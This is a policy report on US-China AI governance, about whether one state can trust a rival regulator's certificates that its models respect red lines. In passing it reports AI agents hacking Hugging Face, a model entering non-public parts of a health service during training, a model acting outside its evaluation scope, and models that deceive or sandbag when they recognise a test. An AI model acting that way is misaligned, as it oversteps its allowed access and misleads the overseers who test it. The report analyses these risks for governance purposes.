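# Relying on a rival state's domestic AI oversight as evidence that it keeps to agreed red lines

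## What it means to rely on a rival's regulators

Relying on a rival state's domestic AI oversight means treating its regulators' findings as evidence that the state keeps to limits both sides have accepted. The issue arises mainly between the United States and China, whose companies build the most powerful AI models. The two governments have begun formal talks on AI risk but have announced no arrangement for examining each other's systems.

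Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model that can write and run software on its own. Before launch, the company completes the tests and self-assessment that Chinese rules require of certain AI services as part of a security assessment, and the authorities approve the service. Chinese officials then cite that approval to their American counterparts as evidence that the model cannot carry out a damaging cyberattack by itself, an ability that both governments (in this example) have promised to keep out of their models. The Americans have never run the model or seen the test questions or raw results, and they cannot tell whether the version the regulator examined is the one now running in the company's data centres. They have a statement from a rival government, which they can ignore, accept as proof, or use to adjust their estimate of the risk. If they adjust it, they need some idea of how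 far.

Chinese officials would face the same gaps if an American developer submitted a model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests advanced AI, and Washington told Beijing that the results were reassuring. They also have their own grounds for suspicion. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the technological lead of American labs as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American developers have also had accidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI also disclosed that, a month earlier, one of its models had entered non-public parts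 of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Testing the finished product at release would reveal little about an accident of that sort.

This report uses "certificate" to mean any statement by a state's regulator or testing body that a model passed its checks. Specialists disagree about how far a foreign government should trust one. Some want states to exchange information about their oversight without treating that information as proof of compliance. Others think an international body could audit each state's oversight system and vouch for it. A more sceptical group would trust only verification that does not go through the rival's government.

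### Red lines, and why outsiders struggle to check them

A red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or be able to do, that states or developers agree no one may cross. One list with both Chinese and Western signatories comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists. Participants signed its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which contains five red lines, in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and meant to extend it at later meetings.

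| Red line | The limit | What a checker would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | No system can copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | How much human involvement counts as approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | No system acts to increase its power and influence unduly | Where the ordinary pursuit of a task ends and undue gain begins |
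| Assisting weapon development | No system substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much the model adds to what a person could do without it |
| Cyberattacks | No system can autonomously execute cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How the model performs against real defences with nobody steering it |
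| Deception | No system can consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other lines | Whether the results of all the other tests are sound |

Much of this wording concerns what a model can do, so a developer could breach the cyberattack line with a model that has never attacked anyone. There may be no victim or event for a foreign intelligence service to notice. The words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" also let each regulator set its own threshold, so two regulators could both certify compliance in good faith while holding their developers to quite different standards.

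Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that are easier to monitor than AI. A missile needs a factory and a base, satellites can photograph its silo, and it doesn't change while someone counts it. Advanced chips are small, but they come from few factories, and in the quantities that matter they fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy and store almost anywhere, and observers can't tell from the outside of a data centre what the models inside can do.

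Having the file would not be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability either. Testers find such abilities by running the model with suitable instructions and tools, so a model that fails at a dangerous task may lack the ability or may have been tested poorly. The developer can also train the model further after the test, or connect it to software that lets it act in new ways. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the scientists' next meeting, in Venice that September, acknowledges that testing can alert people to risks but gives only a "coarse-grained" understanding of a model, too little to guarantee safety.

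The red line on deception creates a problem that missile inspectors never faced. If a model can mislead the people who test it, even a competent and honest regulator may issue a false certificate. A state that relies on a rival's regulator therefore has to trust the regulator's science as well as its motives.

### Direct access and indirect assurance

Direct access means that one state, or an inspector it trusts, tests the other's models or inspects its facilities. Indirect assurance is evidence of compliance that comes from the other state's own regulators or testing bodies. In China, this evidence could come from security assessments and from filing (*bei'an*), the procedure by which a provider registers an algorithm or a generative AI service with the authorities. In the West, the main candidates are tests by government safety institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

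Direct access to a rival's models would give better evidence than indirect assurance, but few governments would grant a rival the access needed. To find out whether a model can help design a weapon or break into a network, an examiner needs extensive use of it, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. Even shallow access has become sensitive, as the dispute over distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) shows. Lim and Kok write that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to take output from American models, and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. A government that objects to what a rival's companies learn by querying its models is very unlikely to let the rival's officials examine them more deeply.

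Beijing's position suggests that it has a matching worry, though its officials have not spelled it out. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent has said that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre would learn whether that is true, and American officials could adjust their export controls accordingly. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

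Another advantage of indirect assurance is that much of what it requires already exists. Both countries check some of their own developers' models for their own purposes, and either could share some of the results without handing over a model. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, expects cooperation to begin at about this level, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. He also warned that distrust between the governments could delay even these exchanges.

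The strongest reason to rely on a rival's regulators is probably that the two governments' interests partly overlap. Neither wants to lose control of a company or model within its borders. If a developer or model crosses a red line without the government's knowledge or against its wishes, the breach is unsanctioned, and the domestic regulator has its own reasons to look for it. In a state-backed breach, which the government ordered or knowingly tolerates, the regulator answers to the party at fault, and its certificate may be part of the concealment. How much indirect assurance can offer depends heavily on which kind of breach the receiving state fears. The American charge that Beijing knew of the distillation campaigns suggests that Washington does not see a clear line between the two.

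### The idea in the scientists' dialogues

The IDAIS statements have included proposals to build international limits on top of domestic oversight since Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell initiated the series in October 2023. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the series with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met from 1957 onwards and helped prepare the ground for several nuclear treaties. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the agreements Gardels lists, limited launchers and radars, which each side could watch from orbit, whereas a rival's domestic AI oversight can't be observed that way.

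The first meeting's statement, IDAIS (2023), already gave regulators a central role. The scientists recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability threshold and independent audits of developers. They also wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross red lines. They did not address how one country's government would come to believe another country's regulator.

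In Beijing the participants went further and asked states to immediately require domestic registration of models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that each government could see the most advanced AI within its borders. Domestic regulators would then adopt globally aligned requirements against crossing the five lines. To give states a reason to comply, the participants proposed that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's regulations met the global standards, "as determined by an international audit". The auditors would thus examine a state's regulation and leave the testing of individual models to the state. The participants did not specify whether the audit would cover only the written rules or also how officials apply them. This is a large omission because a state can have good rules and enforce them selectively.

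The Venice statement, the most detailed of the series on this point, calls for developers to show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as the Beijing five. States would agree on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The version that Gardels reproduces has a less strict definition, under which the developer demonstrates a low probability of harm in a transparent and explainable manner. Regulators in two countries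 could easily require quite different documents and call both of them safety cases.

The Venice signatories expected national frameworks to vary, and urged states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability". Mutual recognition, the most ambitious form of indirect assurance, means that states accept each other's assessments as equivalent to their own. The signatories did not think trust alone would be enough, so they proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted minimum measures such as model registration. They also asked for funds to develop methods by which states could check a developer's test results without exposing secrets. They wrote that such methods might in future let states verify each other's claims, including compliance with the safety frameworks and declarations of large training runs. By their own account,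 then, the tools for checking mutual recognition still had to be developed when they recommended it.

A fourth dialogue followed in Shanghai in 2025 and a fifth in London in 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the London participants warned that non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They called on states to recognise a common threat and coordinate prevention. Indirect assurance is well suited to this kind of threat, because a government that fears criminals and terrorists has little to gain from a lax regulator. However, the signatories of all these statements are scientists and governance experts, and their red lines do not bind any government.

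### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Governments have moved more slowly. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, as Lim and Kok note.

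On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the first session was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

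Trump played down expectations before the Washington summit later that week. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and as saying that China took the same position. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House on the same day. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced two commitments, a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI scheduled for November.

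ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' summit statements. The White House named the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "in November". Both governments committed to exchanging views on risks and benefits, which is far less than accepting each other's test results. A state would use the incident channel to report failures rather than to issue certificates, but a record of honest alerts might in time make its certificates easier to believe. Two days after the summit statements, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that Beijing would continue the dialogue but described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges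 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent came closer to discussing domestic oversight than any other official had in public that autumn. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. Such an exchange would at least help each government understand what the other's certificates are based on. But China's public summary of the planned talks did not list testing as a subject, as EconoTimes pointed out a week later, and neither government had by then announced a date for the November round, said who would staff the incident channel or defined a reportable incident. On the day of Bessent's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there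 had been technical-level conversations but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it remains unconfirmed whether officials also held the promised round of the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention a dialogue session. Bessent did not mention one either in the remarks that AsiaOne published after the trip. Officials may have met quietly, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the round.

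The meeting produced statements of principle. Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent reported a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

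That understanding is the closest the two governments came to agreeing a red line in 2026, and it differs greatly from the five that the scientists drew up in Beijing. It is also hard to verify through indirect assurance, because a regulator's certificate for a commercial chatbot is no evidence of whether a person or a machine gives the order in a military command centre. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

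## The view that states should share information about oversight without treating it as proof

Bessent expects American and Chinese officials to exchange testing practices. The most modest view is that such information can be useful even if it proves nothing about compliance. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls his version of this view "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He wants each government to reduce AI risks for its own reasons and to keep the other informed about how it does so.

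### Acting in parallel

Sheehan thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) supports this view, reporting that Trump warned in Shenzhen in November that regulation could hamper innovation. But Sheehan argues that governments can act without an agreement, because reducing the risks serves their own national security whatever the rival does. A model that escapes its developer's control first endangers the country that built it. The most important decisions will therefore be domestic, and diplomacy can help inform them.

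One benefit Sheehan expects from talks is safer models in both countries, which matters to each because an accident in either could cause harm across borders. Officials could compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that, at a Brookings event in October, Sheehan added the problems of models behaving differently once they recognise a test and of building closed test environments that can contain them. This benefit requires little trust, because the receiving side can try a test on its own models to see whether it works. However, knowing how to test for an ability can come close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Where direct technical exchange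 seems too risky, he would have officials discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

The other benefit is that sharing information could ease the race between the two countries. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has sacrificed safety to build the most powerful system first. That assumption gives them a reason to hurry too. Bessent reasoned similarly on 8 September, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

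Evidence that Chinese developers test their models seriously would weaken the assumption that they are reckless. It would not address Bessent's point, though, because a country can test carefully and still refuse to slow down. An exchange could also reveal that Chinese developers have few safeguards, which would give American officials a more accurate picture of the risk but no less reason to hurry.

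### Confidence in a rival's understanding

Sheehan wants talks to build each government's confidence in the other's understanding of the technology, its risks and the ways to reduce them. He doesn't expect either to trust the other's intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans can't take their word for it. But he writes that it often becomes clear during a dialogue whether the other side has thought seriously about the risk and put effort into building safeguards.

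Sheehan doesn't spell out why talk should reveal this, but the likely reason is that an explanation is harder to fake than a promise. Suppose an American specialist asks how Chinese testers would notice a model that deliberately does badly on a dangerous task. A tester who has worked on the problem can describe which methods failed, which gave false alarms, and what the team did with results it could not interpret, while an official who has only read a briefing can say little more than that the problem is important. The American can also compare the answer with results from US laboratories and ask a follow-up question that a briefing would not cover.

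People who give a very good answer may still not act on what they know. Sheehan accepts this, and treats understanding as data to combine with an analysis of the other side's interests. In one such analysis, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party's core interest is to stay in power, which a rogue AI could threaten by causing nationwide chaos. The think tank also thinks the party probably fears a rushed American release more than an accident at a Chinese lab, because the party believes it has its own labs under control. If so, Beijing's curiosity about American safeguards may well be sincere, but its regulators could be complacent about Chinese developers.

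Confidence in a rival's regulators is most useful against breaches the state has not approved, because a regulator who understands how models mislead testers is more likely to catch them. It offers little protection against a state-backed breach, because officials who know how to test for a forbidden ability may also know how to conceal it.

### Keeping the exchange apart from bargaining

Sheehan would reject a Chinese offer of safety measures in return for looser American controls on chip exports, because he thinks a half-hearted concession could not sustain the effort that safety requires. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, base their proposal on keeping safety work separate from such bargains. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they assess and mitigate a short list of risks,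 such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither government would make adopting a test or restraint conditional on the other doing the same. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

The separation should also make the information more reliable, since a government that expects something in return for its safety measures has a motive to exaggerate them. MacCarthy and Schonander's model for any understandings that emerge is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. In their reading, the presidents negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and each had his own reasons for following the policy.

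Neither official attempt so far has met these conditions. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024 while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into political and trade complaints. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the two sides more evenly, describing a channel run by generalists without technical capacity or authority over advanced models. The September 2026 session was part of the trade consultations, which is nearly the opposite of what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend.

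The Center for American Progress wants a broader exchange. Before the September session, it proposed a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, in which each side would explain how it uses testing and restrictions to "pace the frontier", or moderate the speed of AI development. Like Sheehan, it considers mutual trust unnecessary. It also suggested that the Americans begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face hack and take questions from the Chinese. This would be a good way to start, because a state is more believable when it describes its own failures than when it describes its procedures.

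### What Chinese officials and scholars ask for

Chinese officials have mostly spoken in general terms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented the AI dialogue as part of building a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equality, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet of the state broadcaster CCTV, gives more detail in CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026). Interviewed there, Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University security scholar and a central figure in the unofficial US-China talks, confirms that an incident channel and preventing AI misuse both serve Chinese interests. An unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations adds that time was very short in September, so the two sides mainly set out their attitudes and concerns.

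The outlet wants the governments first to agree on how to classify and grade risks, including which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. It then wants them to settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one fails to report. The demand for consequences goes beyond the voluntary sharing that MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind. A shorter version, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, adds a call for full Chinese participation and for more countries to have a voice.

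Definitions come first on this list partly because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Yuyuan Tantian also says that Americans worry about catastrophe for humanity, while the Chinese worry about specific harms that arise in use. It reports that Americans in unofficial talks have often asked whether Chinese companies, experts and citizens worry about losing control of AI, and that the answers have given the impression that the two sides' positions differ. This is a difficulty for Sheehan's argument, because an official who hears "safety" and replies about harmful content may seem ignorant of a risk when the two sides are discussing different things.

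The gap may be narrower than the outlet suggests. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, the Chinese scholar Zheng Youde (2026) supports Sheehan's proposal and cites the latest version of China's AI safety governance framework, which covers models that obtain resources without permission, deceive evaluators or break out of isolation. These risks overlap with the scientists' red lines. Zheng writes that the two countries can cooperate without their systems converging. He thinks Americans could learn from China's experience with filing, technical standards and the labelling of AI-generated content, and Chinese regulators could learn from American work on testing advanced models. He would keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), trade secrets and sensitive training data out of the exchange.

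Another CCTV post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, took a harder line before the September talks. It argued that Washington should investigate its own companies and submit them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict model releases. It also called for the two sides to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition. In effect, the post asked for evidence that American oversight constrains American companies.

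### What talks could add to published rules

An American official can read China's AI regulations and governance framework without meeting anyone. The documents set out risks and duties, but it's hard to tell from them how examiners judge a borderline model, whether a bad result reaches someone with the power to stop a release, or whether anyone has ever used that power. The Asia Society finds that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the most advanced models and has authority across the relevant ministries. It also sees no sign that China's technical institutes have links to the security services comparable to those that let CAISI test models under classified conditions. A few hours with the people who run the tests could show whether these impressions are right.

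A Chinese official might learn even more from the same meeting, because Washington publishes less about its reviews of advanced models. The Center for American Progress complains that the administration has kept secret its "voluntary framework" for releasing these models. According to the Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its model evaluations.

How much either side learns will depend on whom the other sends. The Asia Society warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most, and that its foreign ministry cannot itself assess the risks of particular models. When a reporter asked in October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. If Chinese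 diplomats gave vague answers, the Americans would learn little about what China's testers know.

### Staged candour

A government could also prepare its delegation to give a false impression. It would struggle to fake expertise in front of specialists, but it could send real experts whose advice it ignores. The Americans could then correctly conclude that some people in China understand the risk, but they should not infer that Chinese regulators or developers act on that understanding. Sheehan's distinction still holds in this case, but such deception is a bigger problem for his hope that talks will show what safeguards the other side uses.

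Both sides also have reasons to hold back. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the talks in July as a way to see China's successes and failures in AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as saying that they also help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese delegate who read this would have good reason to say less. Zheng notes that American labs warn about AI while continuing to race. He accepts that the risks are real but does not rule out that the companies use talk of safety to strengthen their competitive position.

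Repeated meetings offer some protection against false accounts, which have to stay consistent with later answers and with events. The receiving side can also ask about incidents it already knows about. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among those that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations in 2026. If Chinese officials described what went wrong and what the company changed, their account of less visible matters would deserve somewhat more weight. Evasion would be harder to interpret, since the officials might be protecting the company's secrets or might not know the answer.

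### Whether commitments can wait

Critics of the modest position want the talks to produce limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, says one goal should be agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The case for limits is that a government can fully understand a danger and still accept it for fear of falling behind. Parallel action should work for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. It is much less likely to produce a long delay in releasing a powerful model, because a state that delays alone may lose its lead. Bessent expressed this fear in his remark about pausing.

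MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines and release restrictions might enter the dialogue once gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. James Lewis, a former negotiator with China who spoke at the Brookings event, also thinks arms control is the wrong framework at this stage, because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. The Chinese request to first define serious risks supports this order, since negotiators can hardly limit behaviour they have not agreed how to recognise. Like his critics, McGuire wants a dialogue confined to AI safety and separate from export controls.

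But the reply assumes that there is enough time. The Asia Society expects the first lasting arrangements to take at least one to two years, and the companies release stronger models every few months. MacCarthy and Schonander also weaken their own answer by concluding that the parties should not aim even for shared norms, which leaves it unclear how red lines would get onto the agenda. Sheehan calls binding agreements a "bonus" and concedes that his approach may not be enough, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. He does not say how they should tell that it has failed.

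## The view that states' oversight systems can be audited and certified

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a formal, agreed way for governments to tell whether each other's oversight works, which talks about testing would not provide. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit each state's system for overseeing AI and certify the state if it met international standards. The state's own regulator would continue to deal with companies and models. States without a certificate would lose access to the markets of certified states. In Beijing the following year, the IDAIS scientists called for a similar audit but did not describe how it would work.

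Under this arrangement, which Trager and colleagues call jurisdictional certification, an American official would weigh both the Chinese regulator's certificate for a model and the IAIO's certificate for China's oversight system.

### From minimum standards to market access

Under the plan, the leading regulators would first share their practices and help other governments set up similar agencies. States would then agree on minimum standards, and the IAIO would work out the details with national regulators, companies and researchers.

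Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, based on licences that every certified state would have to require by law. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Before training, it would tell its regulator about the data, methods and hardware, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too. They would have to account for their chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report when a customer trained a frontier model.

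States are far from agreeing on such figures. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that proposals for regulating AI by treaty set their lowest threshold at values from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

IAIO auditors would examine whether a state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. They would not normally deal with developers, although a small state without enough technical staff could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

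Certified states would penalise an uncertified country by banning AI products whose supply chains involve it, and they could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to it. A shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban a condition of certification and leaves the export ban optional. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to others. Building penalties into the conditions is meant to solve this by making punishment the default, so that governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that the mechanism could break down if a few large markets left.

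They also acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A company could download a model from an uncertified country and use it to design a product that shows no trace of the model.

### Why secrets would stay at home

Trager and colleagues think states with leading developers would accept this scheme more readily than international inspection, because the officials inspecting each company would work for its home government. Some tests need only a model's answers, but others require access to its internal parameters or training environment. An international inspector with that access could learn the algorithms, data techniques and training settings that give a company its lead. The inspector might pass them on, deliberately or by accident, and hackers might steal whatever the inspectorate stored. Trager and colleagues write that less advanced states are believed to have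 learned secrets in this way through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

In their scheme, the national regulator acts as a "firewall" between the company and the international body. Some information would still reach the international body. Suppose an American company discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The licensing threshold should then fall, but Washington would hint at the discovery by asking to lower it.

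Trager and colleagues suggest handling such cases as the IAEA handles intelligence from its members, with private briefings for the director general and a few staff bound by confidentiality agreements. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. They concede that an unexplained recommendation may persuade fewer governments, and that states at the frontier will sometimes prefer to say nothing.

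### The bodies it copies

The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for international flying. Its auditors examine the government authority that oversees airlines, not the airlines themselves, and look for eight "critical elements". Five cover what the state has set up, such as laws, an aviation authority and qualified inspectors. The other three cover whether the state uses these to license operators properly, keep checking them and make sure they correct safety problems.

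The auditors work through a list of standard questions. As ICAO explains, a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory result:

Score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Every question counts equally, so a state can score well and still fail at something vital. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, called a "significant safety concern", when a state lets an operator fly without meeting minimum standards, creating an immediate risk.

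ICAO had carried out audits or related activities in 187 states by January 2025. Its *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives an average score of 68.67 percent for 2022 to 2024, with only 56.05 percent for accident investigation. In July 2026 ICAO put the worldwide average for 2025 at 69 percent. The greatest weaknesses were in resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. States apparently find it easier to write aviation rules than to apply them, and an AI auditor should expect the same of AI rules.

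ICAO leaves penalties to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities, using the same eight elements. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team typically spends a week in the country. ICAO averages a state's results, but the FAA puts a country in Category 2, the failing grade, if it falls short on even one element. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing flights to the United States under closer surveillance but cannot expand them, and airlines without such flights cannot start any with their own aircraft and crews.

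A national regulator can keep a country's failing rating for years after the country resolves a concern raised by an international body. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) reports that Thailand regained Category 1 ten years after the FAA downgraded it, and eight years after resolving an ICAO safety concern in 2017.

The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists ratings as of April 2025, with China in Category 1 and Russia, Venezuela, Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. The American government therefore already accepts a Chinese regulator's oversight in a field where mistakes kill people. But a plane crash is much harder to hide than a prohibited ability in an AI model.

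The International Maritime Organization (IMO) works in a similar way. It audits how well states comply with its shipping standards but cannot punish them. Ports in other states can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short, and ships that have used that state's ports may face costly inspections and delays.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts more weight on results. Its reviewers check a country's rules against 40 recommendations and also judge whether its system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", so a country with excellent laws and little enforcement can be rated poorly. The FATF places countries with weak measures on its "black" or "grey" list. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to assess outcomes too.

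They also cite these bodies as evidence that certification works. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, though they caution that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew enormously. The aviation figures are weak evidence about audits, however, because ICAO's audit data go back only to 1999, and aircraft and training improved over the same decades.

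### One Chinese and one American developer

Suppose both countries had joined, and consider again the Chinese company with a model that can write and run software on its own. Before training, the company tells a Chinese regulator which data, methods and chips it will use. The data centre checks the company's licence and reports the training run, and the regulator confirms that the run used the declared chips. The company or an outside tester then looks for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided, and the regulator decides who may use the model and how.

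No foreigner has taken part so far. When the IAIO's auditors visit, they ask whether Chinese law requires all these steps and whether the regulator has enough people able to carry them out. If they follow the FATF's example, they also ask what happened when a model did badly. They do not run the model. If China passes, the company can sell products based on the model in the United States.

China would also become eligible for American chips, but Washington could still refuse to sell them, because Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for such exports. This makes the scheme less appealing to Beijing, which would be opening its regulators to an audit with no promise that American chip controls would end.

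An American developer would go through the same steps with an American agency, but Congress would probably have to create the licences first. The administration's framework for releasing advanced models is voluntary. Under the standards that Trager and colleagues sketch, the United States would therefore fail the audit however good CAISI's tests were, and every certified state would have to shut out American AI products, which few American allies would want to do.

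### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition, rather than certification of the regulator, settles what legal effect a regulator's decisions have abroad. States usually grant it on condition that the requirements behind each other's certificates meet a common minimum. Under the version of China's civil aviation law that Trager and colleagues quote, China accepts foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them at least meet ICAO's standards. The signatories in Venice wanted national AI frameworks to move towards something similar.

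The condition concerns the rules under which a foreign official issued the certificate, so it doesn't protect against an official who ignored them. A state that recognises a rival's certificates therefore needs a way to stop relying on them. The model air transport agreement that the FAA cites provides one. Either side can ask for consultations about the other's safety standards, and can restrict the other's airlines if a problem isn't corrected within a reasonable time. It can act before any consultation if the danger is immediate.

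The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has a stricter arrangement in which testing bodies review one another's work and participating jurisdictions may not repeat one another's tests. The ban prevents officials from using extra tests to obstruct foreign products. Between the United States and China, though, it would rule out retesting, the most direct way to discover that a certificate was wrong. Rivals would do better to copy the aviation agreement.

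### Military and intelligence systems

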